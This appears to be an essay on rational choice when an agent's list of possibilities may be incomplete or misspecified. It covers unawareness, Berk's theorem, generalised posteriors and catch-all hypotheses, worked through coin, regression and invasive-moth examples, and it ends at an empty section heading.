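# Acting when one's own list of possibilities may be incomplete

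## What can an agent be unsure of besides the state of the world?

Bayesian decision theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in philosophy, statistics and economics. It describes an agent that starts with a possibility space, the set of ways the world might be to which the agent assigns probabilities. The agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. The agent ranks the available acts by expected utility, the average of an act's utilities over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. It revises its credences by a fixed rule as evidence comes in.

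The theory takes the possibility space as given, but real agents have to list the possibilities themselves, and they leave some out. Economists and computer scientists call this unawareness; Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call it limited awareness. Agents also rely on evidence that may be wrong, and they hold opinions with more or less confidence than their record justifies.

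### A decision about a moth

Steele and Stefánsson build much of their discussion on a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She cares only about eradicating weeds and pests. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep pulling the plants up by hand. As she sees it, the only relevant fact about the world is whether the moth would eat the cactus. Suppose that a successful release is worth 100 to her, a failed one is worth -10 because it wastes resources, and pulling by hand is worth 0.

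| | The moth would eat the cactus | The moth would not eat the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated: 100 | Cactus thrives, resources wasted: −10 |
| Carry on by hand | Cactus thrives: 0 | Cactus thrives: 0 |

If her credence in the left-hand column is 0.6, her credence in the right-hand column has to be 0.4, and releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−10) = 56. Carrying on has an expected utility of 0, so she releases the moth. She would do the same at any credence in the left-hand column above 1/11, or about 0.09.

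The usual argument that the two credences must add up to 1 uses betting. Suppose she had a credence of 0.6 in each column and treated her credences as prices. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the moth would eat the cactus, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it would not. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $1.20 to get back a dollar and loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Avoiding one makes her credences consistent with each other, but not necessarily good.

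When she learns evidence E, she conditionalises, which means her new credence in a hypothesis H is her old credence in H given E. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, her credence that the moth would eat the cactus is 0.6 given a drought and 0.9 given no drought, and she thinks a drought is as likely as not. Her credence in success before she learns anything is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. News of a drought lowers it to 0.6, the figure used above, and news of no drought raises it to 0.9, for an expected utility of 89, but she releases the moth either way.

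All of this can be in order and the release can still be a mistake, because the moth may eat native plants. The table has no place for that outcome, and the conservationist never considers its probability. Suppose a moth that turned on native plants would do damage worth 1,000, whatever it did to the cactus. A probability of 0.056 would then be enough to cancel the expected gain of 56.

The story has a real counterpart in Australia, where the moth did eradicate the cactus in the 1920s. Steele and Stefánsson add that other biological pest controls introduced there did not end so well. The moth's success is poor evidence that anyone's list of possibilities was complete.

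They count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this standard, she can be unaware of a possibility even if she has the concepts needed to describe it. The conservationist, for example, has the concepts of a moth and of a pest but fails to put them together. The people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 were in a worse position. Some saw imported coal as a viable alternative, and coal's effect on the climate, now among the best reasons for having chosen hydropower, played no part in their reasoning. For the purposes of choice, both lapses amount to a missing column in the decision table. Rows, which represent options, can also be missing, such as a targeted chemical control that a modern conservationist might think of.

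### Doubts about the list, the evidence and the confidence

The conservationist might suspect that her list is incomplete because her table lacks a column she can't name. Even if she settled that doubt, she could still have reason to worry about her evidence and her confidence.

The agent can be unsure of her evidence. When she conditionalises on "a drought is coming", she treats the drought as certain. Steele and Stefánsson grant that nobody ordinarily learns future weather with certainty, but the agents in their models expect to learn a proposition only if it is true. If the forecast came from a faulty instrument and no drought is coming, her credence in success has moved to 0.6, when the truth would have moved it to 0.9. This happens even though she applied the rule correctly and had both kinds of weather on her list. The error does not change her choice here, but it could if failure were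 worse.

The conservationist's doubt about her confidence concerns calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. An agent is well calibrated if the claims it holds at 80% are true 80% of the time. Suppose she gave many past releases a 0.6 chance of success, but only one in twenty worked. The average result was 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−10) = −4.5, while she had calculated an expected value of 56 for each release. Her probabilities could be this inaccurate and still satisfy the probability axioms, so checking them for consistency would not have alerted her. Steele and Stefánsson's example of a consistent but foolish agent is someone extremely confident that the moon is made of green cheese. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) gives the similar example of a roulette player who feels lucky and can bet consistently on probabilities that are nothing like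 the wheel's.

These doubts are distinct, but one failing can cause another. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when it is actually losing money and hiding this by fraud. The investor has thought about whether the firm is profitable, so he is overconfident about that question rather than unaware of it. But he may be overconfident because he has never thought of a certain sophisticated kind of fraud. If someone described it to him, he might realise that none of his checks had ruled it out. Steele and Stefánsson likewise think that a longer list of possibilities constrains an agent's credences more, since someone who believes the moon is made of green cheese must also come to hold odd views about telescopes. That seems right, though a longer list does not correct a faulty forecast.

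### Why unawareness is not probability zero

Being unaware of an event differs from giving it probability zero, as Schipper (2025) explains in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. Someone who gives probability zero to the moth's eating native plants is certain that the moth will leave them alone, and would bet her entire wealth on that to win a penny. The unaware conservationist has no such certainty, because the question of whether the moth will eat native plants has never occurred to her.

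An earlier paper, *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011), expresses the difference in terms of choices. Decision theorists call an event null for an agent if changing an act's outcome in that event never changes the agent's preferences. If an agent gives an event probability zero, the event is null but its negation is not, whereas if the agent is unaware of the event, both are null. Schipper's example is buying a firm, which comes with opportunities and liabilities. The buyer may perceive only some of them, depending on her experience or how she reads the fine print.

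The moth's supplier could write a contract of the same kind. One clause makes the conservationist pay for any damage to native plants, and another gives her a refund if there is none. If she is certain that there will be no damage, she ignores the penalty and counts on the refund. If she is unaware of the possibility of damage and skips the fine print, she signs at the same price whatever sums the clauses contain. But reading the clauses would make her aware of it. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that this worry is general, since any choice that could reveal an agent's attitude to an outcome seems likely to make her aware of that outcome.

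Evidence also affects zero credence and unawareness differently. Conditionalising on evidence that had positive probability never raises a credence from zero, so an agent who gave zero credence to the moth becoming a pest will still give it zero after seeing one land on a native plant. The same sight may make an unaware agent think of the possibility for the first time, but she has no earlier credence in it for conditionalisation to update.

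### Expansion and refinement

Awareness growth is considering a possibility for the first time. It can be an expansion, which adds a new alternative, or a refinement, which splits an existing one. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with a tenant who is deciding whether to keep renting or to buy. She has considered that her rent may rise, stay the same or fall. Then she realises that her landlord may sell the apartment. This is incompatible with everything on her list, so her possibility space expands. Next she hears that interest rates may rise. This is compatible with what she had already considered, and it refines her possibility space by splitting each possibility in which she buys into one with higher rates and one without.

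The possibility that the moth eats native plants could enter the table in either way, depending on what the conservationist meant by her columns. If "the moth would eat the cactus" included cases in which it eats other things too, the new possibility splits each column in two. If she had tacitly assumed that the moth would not be a pest, her columns described only harmless moths, and a harmful moth is a new alternative beside them.

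After a refinement, she has to decide how to divide her old credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which already covered everything that could happen. After an expansion, she finds that they covered only part of what could happen, and she must take some probability from the old alternatives if the new one is to have any. She could have prepared for this by listing a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the other listed hypotheses is true. Every later expansion would then count as a refinement of the catch-all.

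### Small worlds and grand worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the classic axioms for expected utility with subjective probabilities, knew that people reason with shortened lists of possibilities. He distinguished the small world a decision-maker has spelled out from the more detailed grand world, which she hasn't spelled out. Schipper quotes him as saying that a state of the smaller world corresponds to a set of states of the larger one. The moth table is a small world with two states, each standing for a vast number of fuller histories, some with droughts and some with half-eaten native plants. Savage considered always reasoning in one world large enough to hold everything, but he objected that the idea is vague and that making it precise would probably ruin its generality.

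According to Binmore, Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Binmore takes a small world to be one in which the decision-maker can consider in advance every piece of information that might reach her, work out what she would believe on receiving it, and adjust her snap judgments until they are consistent. Savage's axioms describe an agent who has finished this work, which nobody can do in a large world. When something happens whose implications the agent never explored, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may then change her mind in a way that Bayes' rule does not allow. Binmore mentions the credit crunch of 2007–2008 and Newton, whom nobody blames for not having explored the possibility that velocities near the speed of light do not add linearly. He keeps Bayesian decision theory as a modelling tool and rejects only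 the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in every situation.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proves that, under plausible conditions, an ordinary state space cannot represent unawareness. Some economists had hoped it could if they weakened what the agent knows about her own ignorance. In a standard model, every proposition is either true or false in each state, and whether the agent knows a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true. The paper assumes that an agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it occurs and does not know that she does not know; that she never knows she is unaware of that particular event; and that she is unaware of her own unawareness of it. Suppose she is unaware of an event. Because she is also unaware of her unawareness, she does not know that she does not know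 she is unaware of the event. But "she does not know that she is unaware of this event" is true in every state, so she fails to know something that is true in every state. An agent who knows whatever is true in every state therefore cannot be unaware of anything. If the agent instead knows whatever follows from each thing she knows, then being unaware of anything means knowing nothing. The paper attributes the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the agent's.

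Researchers dispute how much the theorem rules out. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that it requires the assumptions to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what the agent considers possible. They construct a three-state model in which the assumptions hold at the actual state and the agent is still unaware of something. Holliday avoids the result by slightly weakening one of the assumptions. These replies seem to show that much of the mathematics can be kept, but they do not justify reading the analyst's full list of states as the list the agent has in mind.

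### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Much work in statistics and economics concerns lists of probability models rather than lists of states. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses a three-way division that goes back to Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the agent has a single, fully specified probability model. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in a given set is right, assuming that one of them is. Misspecification means that no model in the set is right.

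The standard illustration of ambiguity is an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities makes both preferences consistent with expected utility, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. These people still know that the urn holds between 0 and 60 black balls, so the true composition is one of 61 they could list. Formenti argues that in matters such as war, disease or an economic slump, people can rarely be sure even that the truth is among the possibilities they have listed.

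The conservationist faces only risk if she takes the 0.6 as settled. Suppose instead that two biologists give her different models, one in which the moth's chance of success is 0.3 and one in which it is 0.8, and she is sure that one of them is right. This is ambiguity, but it is harmless here because the release has a positive expected utility on both models, 23 on the first and 78 on the second. Now suppose both biologists studied only caged moths with nothing else to eat. Both models may then be wrong about moths in the open, and if the real chance is 0.05, the release has a negative expected utility even though it is worthwhile on both models.

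Formenti distinguishes ambiguity from misspecification by the agent's attitude. An agent who faces only ambiguity expects that her beliefs would settle on some model in her set given enough further evidence, while an agent who fears misspecification does not count on this.

An agent's models can all be misspecified even when she is aware of every possibility. The two columns of the moth table cover every possibility that matters to the cactus, but the conservationist's models could still all give them the wrong chances. If her columns had described only harmless moths, every model she built on them would have left out the harmful one, and so would have been misspecified before any evidence led her to expand the list.

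## What does learning from evidence do when the truth is not among the hypotheses?

An agent can keep conditionalising on evidence even if all her models are wrong. Her credences will usually move towards whichever of her models is closest to the truth by a particular measure. She can become almost certain of that model even if it is far from the truth.

Statisticians call her credences before the data the prior and her credences after the data the posterior. Their models are typically families of probability distributions, with one distribution for each value of a parameter θ. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls such a family misspecified if no value of θ gives the distribution the data come from. A badly chosen prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix misspecification. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional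 Bayesian statistics* (2006) gives the basic reason, which is that an agent who starts with all her probability on the model will still have all of it there after seeing the data, even if the truth lies well outside the model.

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted these situations into three kinds in 1994, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues adopt a version of their scheme in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017). A problem is M-closed if the true model is on the list, though nobody knows which it is. It is M-complete if the true model is off the list but the agent has some conception of it, and uses the listed models because they are easier to compute with or explain. It is M-open if she knows that the truth is off the list and cannot write it down, perhaps for lack of time or expertise. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) points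 out that writers do not fully agree on where M-complete ends and M-open begins. The conservationist's problem is M-closed if one of her two biologists is right about the moth. It is M-open if she knows that both models fail outside the cage and has nothing better, though the arithmetic of conditionalising is the same in both cases.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 30% of the time, and that it lands heads 60% of the time. She gives each a credence of 0.5 and starts tossing it.

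Which hypothesis the evidence favors depends on each one's KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the truth. To compute a hypothesis's divergence, divide each outcome's true probability by its probability under the hypothesis, and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting them by the true probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

- For the 0.3 hypothesis: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087 nats per toss.
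- For the 0.6 hypothesis: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020 nats per toss.

The difference is about 0.067 nats per toss, or 6.7 nats over 100 tosses, which gives a likelihood ratio of e^6.7, or roughly 800. Calculating the probabilities directly gives the same ratio. If 50 of the 100 tosses are heads, the sequence has a probability of 0.6^50 × 0.4^50 on the 60% hypothesis and 0.3^50 × 0.7^50 on the other, and the first is about 800 times the second. Her credence in the false hypothesis that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is now about 0.999.

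After 100 tosses, the odds still depend heavily on luck. Swapping one tail for a head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 3.5, so 45 heads would give odds of only 1.5 to 1, while 55 heads would give more than 400,000 to 1. About one in seven runs of 100 tosses favours 0.3. Luck matters much less after 1,000 tosses, when an even split gives odds of about 10^29 to 1 in favour of 0.6.

If the fair coin had been on her list, it would have led the 0.6 hypothesis by about 8 to 1 after 100 evenly split tosses, and by about 700 million to 1 after 1,000. The tosses that made her practically certain of 0.6 were therefore also overwhelming evidence against it. She would still pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss is heads, and at that price she would lose an average of 10 cents per ticket.

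### Berk's theorem

The coin illustrates a general result from Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. For a short list of hypotheses, the reasoning takes only a few steps. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition:

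log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios.

If the observations are independent draws from one true distribution, the average log likelihood ratio approaches its expected value by the law of large numbers. This value is the KL divergence of the second hypothesis minus that of the first, because the expected log of the true probability appears in both divergences and cancels. The log odds therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations, and the odds grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. The prior adds only a fixed amount to the log odds, so it eventually stops mattering, provided that neither hypothesis started with probability zero.

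Berk's theorem also covers models with a continuous parameter. Under certain conditions, nearly all the posterior probability ends up in or near a set that he called the asymptotic carrier. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes this as the set of parameter values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For many well-behaved models, the set contains a single value. But it can contain several, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior keeps shifting among them.

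A second coin shows how this can happen. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and an agent who lists only the biases 0.2 and 0.8. Her credences tend not to stay near one half each, even though both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and every tail divides them by four. The odds therefore depend on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails, which tends to move further from zero as the tosses continue. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, she favours 0.8 by about a million to 1. With 45 heads, she favours 0.2 by as much. A fair coin produces a result at least this lopsided more than a third of the time, and the agent is then almost sure that one of two equally bad hypotheses is right.

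Misspecification can slow learning even when one hypothesis is clearly closer to the truth. If the true bias is 0.6 and the list is still 0.2 and 0.8, 50 tosses have about a 10% chance of failing to favour 0.8. If the true bias were 0.8, that chance would be less than one in ten thousand.

Berk's reasoning assumes that the agent only observes. But the conservationist chooses where to release her moths, and the model closest to the truth at dry sites may not be closest at wet ones. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies agents whose actions affect the data they see. Earlier work had shown that if her mix of actions settles down, her beliefs concentrate on the models closest to the truth given that mix. The 2019 paper shows that even if the mix doesn't settle, her beliefs concentrate on models whose divergence from the truth is close to the smallest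 attainable given her actions so far, though which models those are can change as her actions change.

### Ranking a list without testing it

An agent computes a hypothesis's posterior probability by multiplying its prior by the probability it gave the data, then dividing by the sum of these products over the whole list. That sum shows how well the list as a whole predicted the data, and statisticians use similar information when they check a model's predictions against what happened, but conditionalising divides it out. If every hypothesis had given the data a probability a million times smaller, the posteriors would not change. A posterior of 0.999 therefore means that one hypothesis is far more probable than its listed rivals, but it is no evidence that any hypothesis on the list is adequate.

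This makes the number hard to interpret when the agent already knows that every model on her list is false. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the main objection to averaging models by their probabilities in the M-open setting is that it seems incoherent to give prior probabilities to models while knowing that the true one is not among them. Jewson presents a response from Pier Giovanni Bissiri and colleagues, in which the ordinary posterior is the distribution over θ that minimises the sum of the expected negative log-likelihood of the data and the KL divergence from the prior. The posterior is then a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior, whether or not any θ is true. That seems a good defence of the formula for someone who accepts this measure of a good compromise, but it does not make 0.999 a sensible price for a bet that the coin lands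 heads 60% of the time.

Yao and colleagues conclude that one should stop weighting models by their posterior probabilities in M-open problems. With enough data, those probabilities concentrate on the single closest model, even when a mixture would predict better. For the first coin, a weight of 2/3 on the 0.6 hypothesis and 1/3 on the 0.3 hypothesis would give the true probability of heads, 0.5. The agent's equal starting weights give 0.45, but after enough tosses her estimate ends up at 0.6, which is further from the truth.

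Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which weights the models so that their mixture best predicts each data point from all the others. If half the tosses were heads, stacking would give a weight of 2/3 to the bias of 0.6 and 1/3 to the bias of 0.3. It would help much less with a coin whose bias is 0.9, since no mixture of 0.3 and 0.6 can give heads a probability above 0.6.

### Why credible intervals lose their coverage

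Scientists often report a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the parameter with a posterior probability of 0.95. Its coverage is how often such intervals would contain the true value if one repeated the study many times. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a 95% credible interval has a coverage of about 95% under standard conditions when the model is correct and the sample is large.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution, but one with the wrong width. This distribution is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the data most probable. As data accumulate, the estimate converges to the KL-closest value.

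After n observations, the posterior variance is about V⁻¹/n, where V measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around its peak. The true variance of the estimate from one sample to the next is V⁻¹MV⁻¹/n, where M is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood across observations. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, M equals V and the two variances agree. Otherwise they generally differ, and the posterior's width misstates how much the estimate varies between samples.

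Kleijn and van der Vaart give a simple example. An analyst is estimating an average and assumes the observations have a variance of 1, when their true variance is σ². Her 95% interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the estimate, but it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval contains the true average only about 67% of the time. Even with a million observations, that figure stays the same, because both widths shrink at the same rate. If σ is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be and almost always contains the true average. Depending on σ, the interval's chance of containing the true average can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

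The conservationist could make the same mistake by overcounting her evidence. Suppose she treats 400 releases as independent, but she made them in batches of four, and the weather that day made each batch succeed or fail together. She has only 100 independent results. The standard error of her estimated success rate is twice what she thinks, and her 95% intervals again cover the true rate only about 67% of the time.

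In both examples the interval is at least centred on something worth knowing, which is not always the case. In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) fitted a straight line to noisy data from a sine curve, using 15, 50 and then 250 data points. The band of uncertainty around the line narrowed with each increase in data, although no straight line follows a sine curve.

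### A regression that half the data made too easy

Misspecification can be harmful even if the model is wrong only in some minor respect and contains the right answer to the question at hand. Grünwald and van Ommen built an example of this. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The best prediction of y is therefore zero, whatever x is.

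A standard Bayesian method then chose among polynomials in x, from a flat line up to a curve of degree 50. The list included the flat line at zero, which was the KL-closest option, and the prior gave the flat-line model substantial probability. The models were wrong only in assuming that the noise was equally strong everywhere, when half of the points had none.

As the data grew, the posterior put most of its probability on increasingly complex curves, which predicted badly. The points at (0, 0) caused this even though they lay exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same method on the other points alone, it did very well.

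In their main experiments, they replaced the powers of x with 50 or 100 separate variables, of which only four affected y. With 50 variables, the average squared error of standard Bayes over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best listed model. Standard Bayes was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 variables. When the model was correct, the extra variables did not harm standard Bayes.

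Late recovery is consistent with Berk's theorem, which describes the limit but not how long it takes to approach it. The results suggest that recovery would never happen with infinitely many variables, though Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that this kind of failure can be permanent in a more artificial classification problem. The known theorems that guarantee convergence to the KL-closest distribution need stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is right.

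Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the difference between a mixture of models and its members. A Bayesian predicts with the posterior-weighted average of the listed distributions. Suppose many wiggly curves all pass close to (0, 0) but disagree elsewhere. Their average gives confident predictions at zero and vague ones everywhere else, which resembles the real noise pattern better than any single listed model can. The mixture therefore gives the data a high probability, and the curves in it keep their posterior weight. But most of these curves predict y worse than the flat line does, and so does their average. This cannot happen if the list contains every mixture of its members, but for ordinary regression such a list would be impractically large.

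### Giving the evidence less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the agent learn more slowly. A generalised posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

π(θ | y, η) ∝ π(θ) × p(y | θ)^η

Here π(θ) is the prior, p(y | θ) is the probability of the data y given θ, and ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary conditionalisation, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With η at 0.4, ten observations count as much as four normally would.

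They choose η with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate η, it goes through the data in order and, at each point, computes the expected log-loss from predicting the next observation with a single θ drawn at random from the current generalised posterior. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. SafeBayes picks the η with the smallest total loss. In the polynomial example with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and slightly worse when the model was right.

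Grünwald and van Ommen tried the standard Bayesian approach of treating η as another unknown and learning it from the data. They picked the η under which the Bayesian predictions gave the data the highest probability, but it stayed close to 1 and the predictions did not improve. A related test in ridge regression, where η controls how strongly the method shrinks coefficients towards zero, also went badly. The usual criterion failed because it scores the mixture's predictions, which were already scoring well. SafeBayes works by scoring the mixture's members separately.

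Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, agree that one cannot put a prior on the learning rate η and estimate it along with the other parameters from the same data. They instead update a prior on η according to how well each rate performs on held-out data. Their posteriors beat standard Bayes on simulated test data, and the method found good or nearly optimal settings in a large text-analysis problem. The choice of score still matters. When Grünwald and van Ommen set η by leaving out one data point at a time, squared error worked well but log-loss failed badly. One of the two criteria that Lee and colleagues propose is a form of log-loss.

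Other ways of setting η can fail without any sign. One proposal is to use the smallest η at which the model passes a particular predictive check. Le (2026) proves in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that for a standard linear model with normal noise of unknown variance and a conventional uninformative prior, the result of this check does not depend on the data, so the analyst could work out η before collecting any. In Le's simulations, the rule's 90% prediction intervals covered 97–99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from an η chosen on held-out data.

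Even a well-chosen η changes how fast the agent learns, but usually not what she ends up believing. In the first coin example, a rate of 0.4 would reduce the odds in favour of 0.6 after 100 evenly split tosses from 800 to 1 to about 14 to 1, but after 250 such tosses they would be back at 800 to 1. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that once the sample is large enough for the posterior to concentrate, all learning rates within a fixed positive range give nearly the same predictions. In small samples, the rate can still make a real difference.

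Jewson's review explains that a rate below 1 widens the posterior and so guards against overconfidence about parameters. For the analyst who assumed a variance of 1 when it was 4, a rate of 1/4 would restore the 95% coverage of her interval for the average. But a single rate cannot in general correct the intervals for several parameters at once, since one may need widening when another does not. The lower rate also would not improve her forecasts of individual observations, which would still assume a variance of 1. Her 95% range for the next observation would contain it only about 67% of the time. McLatchie and colleagues say more generally that tempering does not restore the calibration of predictions from a misspecified model.

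A more thorough repair replaces the log-likelihood with a different measure of fit, so that the agent converges on a different member of the family. This can help because log-loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so a few outliers can determine which member is KL-closest. Other losses limit their influence. However, the width of the posterior then depends on the scale of the loss, which is arbitrary. Doubling the loss does not move its minimum but makes the agent more confident, so she has to calibrate the scale separately. Jewson stresses that the generalised formula alone does not guarantee that the resulting uncertainty is meaningful.

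White and colleagues object that generalised posteriors of this kind still narrow as data accumulate, whether or not any member of the family fits. They prefer methods that score the whole posterior by how well its averaged predictions match the data, which can keep it wide when no single parameter value fits. In their tests on a polynomial model and a model of groundwater contamination, this gave better estimates of uncertainty than standard inference. The approach is sensible for forecasting, but averaged predictions also caused standard Bayes to go wrong in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, where the goal was to find the right line. Jewson notes that a better model would remove many of these problems, but even some very complex models may be misspecified.

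## Can a "none of the above" hypothesis complete the list?

Conditionalising does not test the list itself, so an agent who doubts her list might add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". The longer list is sure to contain the truth, since either one of the named hypotheses is true or none of them is. But to conditionalise using this list, she needs to know how probable the catch-all is and how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

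In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony made the catch-all hypothesis part of a theory of scientific inference. On his account, scientists assign probabilities to the hypotheses someone has seriously proposed, and the catch-all covers everything else. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reports that he advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) quotes his view that each investigation sets up its own "local" universe of discourse, and that the probability axioms strictly govern calculations only within it.

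### Savage, Barnard and Lindley

Savage had already defended the catch-all in a discussion published in 1962, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* reproduces in part. The British statistician George Barnard had objected that probabilities add up to 1 only over a complete list, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. He argued that allowing for a hypothesis nobody has thought of removes the total needed to turn likelihoods into probabilities.

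Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be particularly vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality". But he thought the method workable for anyone who could say in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable.

His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Californium might not have a melting point, since it could turn straight into a gas or behave like glass, but asking for the melting point suggests that it has one. Bayes' theorem still gives a probability distribution for the melting point, assuming there is one. That calculation doesn't use the probability that there is no melting point, or the probability of the thermometer reading if there is none.

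Barnard objected that nobody knows the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, called this a red herring. He said that a posterior describes only the hypotheses people have suggested, and that if someone thinks of a brilliant new one tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". Another statistician objected that the new hypothesis's prior would then be zero one day and more than zero the next. Lindley replied that he could reserve a probability of ε for other hypotheses. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance".

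Barnard then imagined giving each of two pennies a probability of one third of being unbiased, having considered a different list of alternatives for each. He saw no reason to treat them alike. If the catch-all has probability 0.01 for the first penny and 0.5 for the second, for example, the overall probabilities of being unbiased are 0.33 and 0.17. Lindley answered that one third means the same thing in both cases, and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard said this made sense only if he knew the truth was on the list. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition fails, but Barnard said this was not what they were aiming at.

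Conditional probabilities are meaningful and one can bet on them, as Lindley said. But as Barnard said, they do not give the odds on a hypothesis against everything else that might be true. Barnard considered those odds the only thing probability could offer that likelihood could not.

### The missing likelihood

Suppose the conservationist tests her moths at a small site. She assigns a probability of 0.6 to birds being the main threat there, 0.3 to parasitic wasps, and 0.1 to something else. Then all the moths die in one night. She calculates that the probability of this was 0.02 if the main threat is birds and 0.01 if it is wasps. The probability if the main threat is something else is x.

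The total by which she divides to find each posterior is therefore 0.012 + 0.003 + 0.1x.

| Main threat | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior if x = 0 | Posterior if x = 0.01 | Posterior if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Wasps | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Something else | 0.1 | x | 0 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

The value of x depends on what the threat could be other than birds or wasps. The deaths were almost certain if the threat is pesticide drifting over from a farm, but very unlikely if it is a food shortage that weakens moths over several weeks. To calculate x, she would have to average the probability of the deaths over all such hypotheses, weighting each by how probable it would be if birds and wasps were ruled out. She doesn't have a list of those hypotheses, and thinking harder about birds and wasps won't give her one.

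Some of her judgments do not depend on x. Birds remain four times as probable as wasps, because x scales both posteriors by the same factor. She can pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if birds are the main threat, as long as the ticket is refunded if the answer is neither birds nor wasps. She also knows that the probability of birds is at most 0.80, and that the evidence counts against wasps, whose probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.20 or less.

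Without the refund, a fair price for the ticket could be anywhere from 10 to 80 cents. She can't even tell whether the evidence supports birds, because their probability rises above its starting value of 0.6 only if x is below 0.05.

The same division appears in her choices. Suppose nets against birds cost 50 and are worth 100 if birds are the main threat, and a treatment against wasps has the same cost and the same value if wasps are the main threat. She should prefer the nets to the treatment whatever x is. But buying the nets is better than buying nothing only if the probability of birds is above 0.5, which requires x to be below 0.09. With the catch-all on her list, she can therefore compare remedies for the named threats, but she cannot say whether any of them is worth buying.

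### Objective and subjective catch-alls

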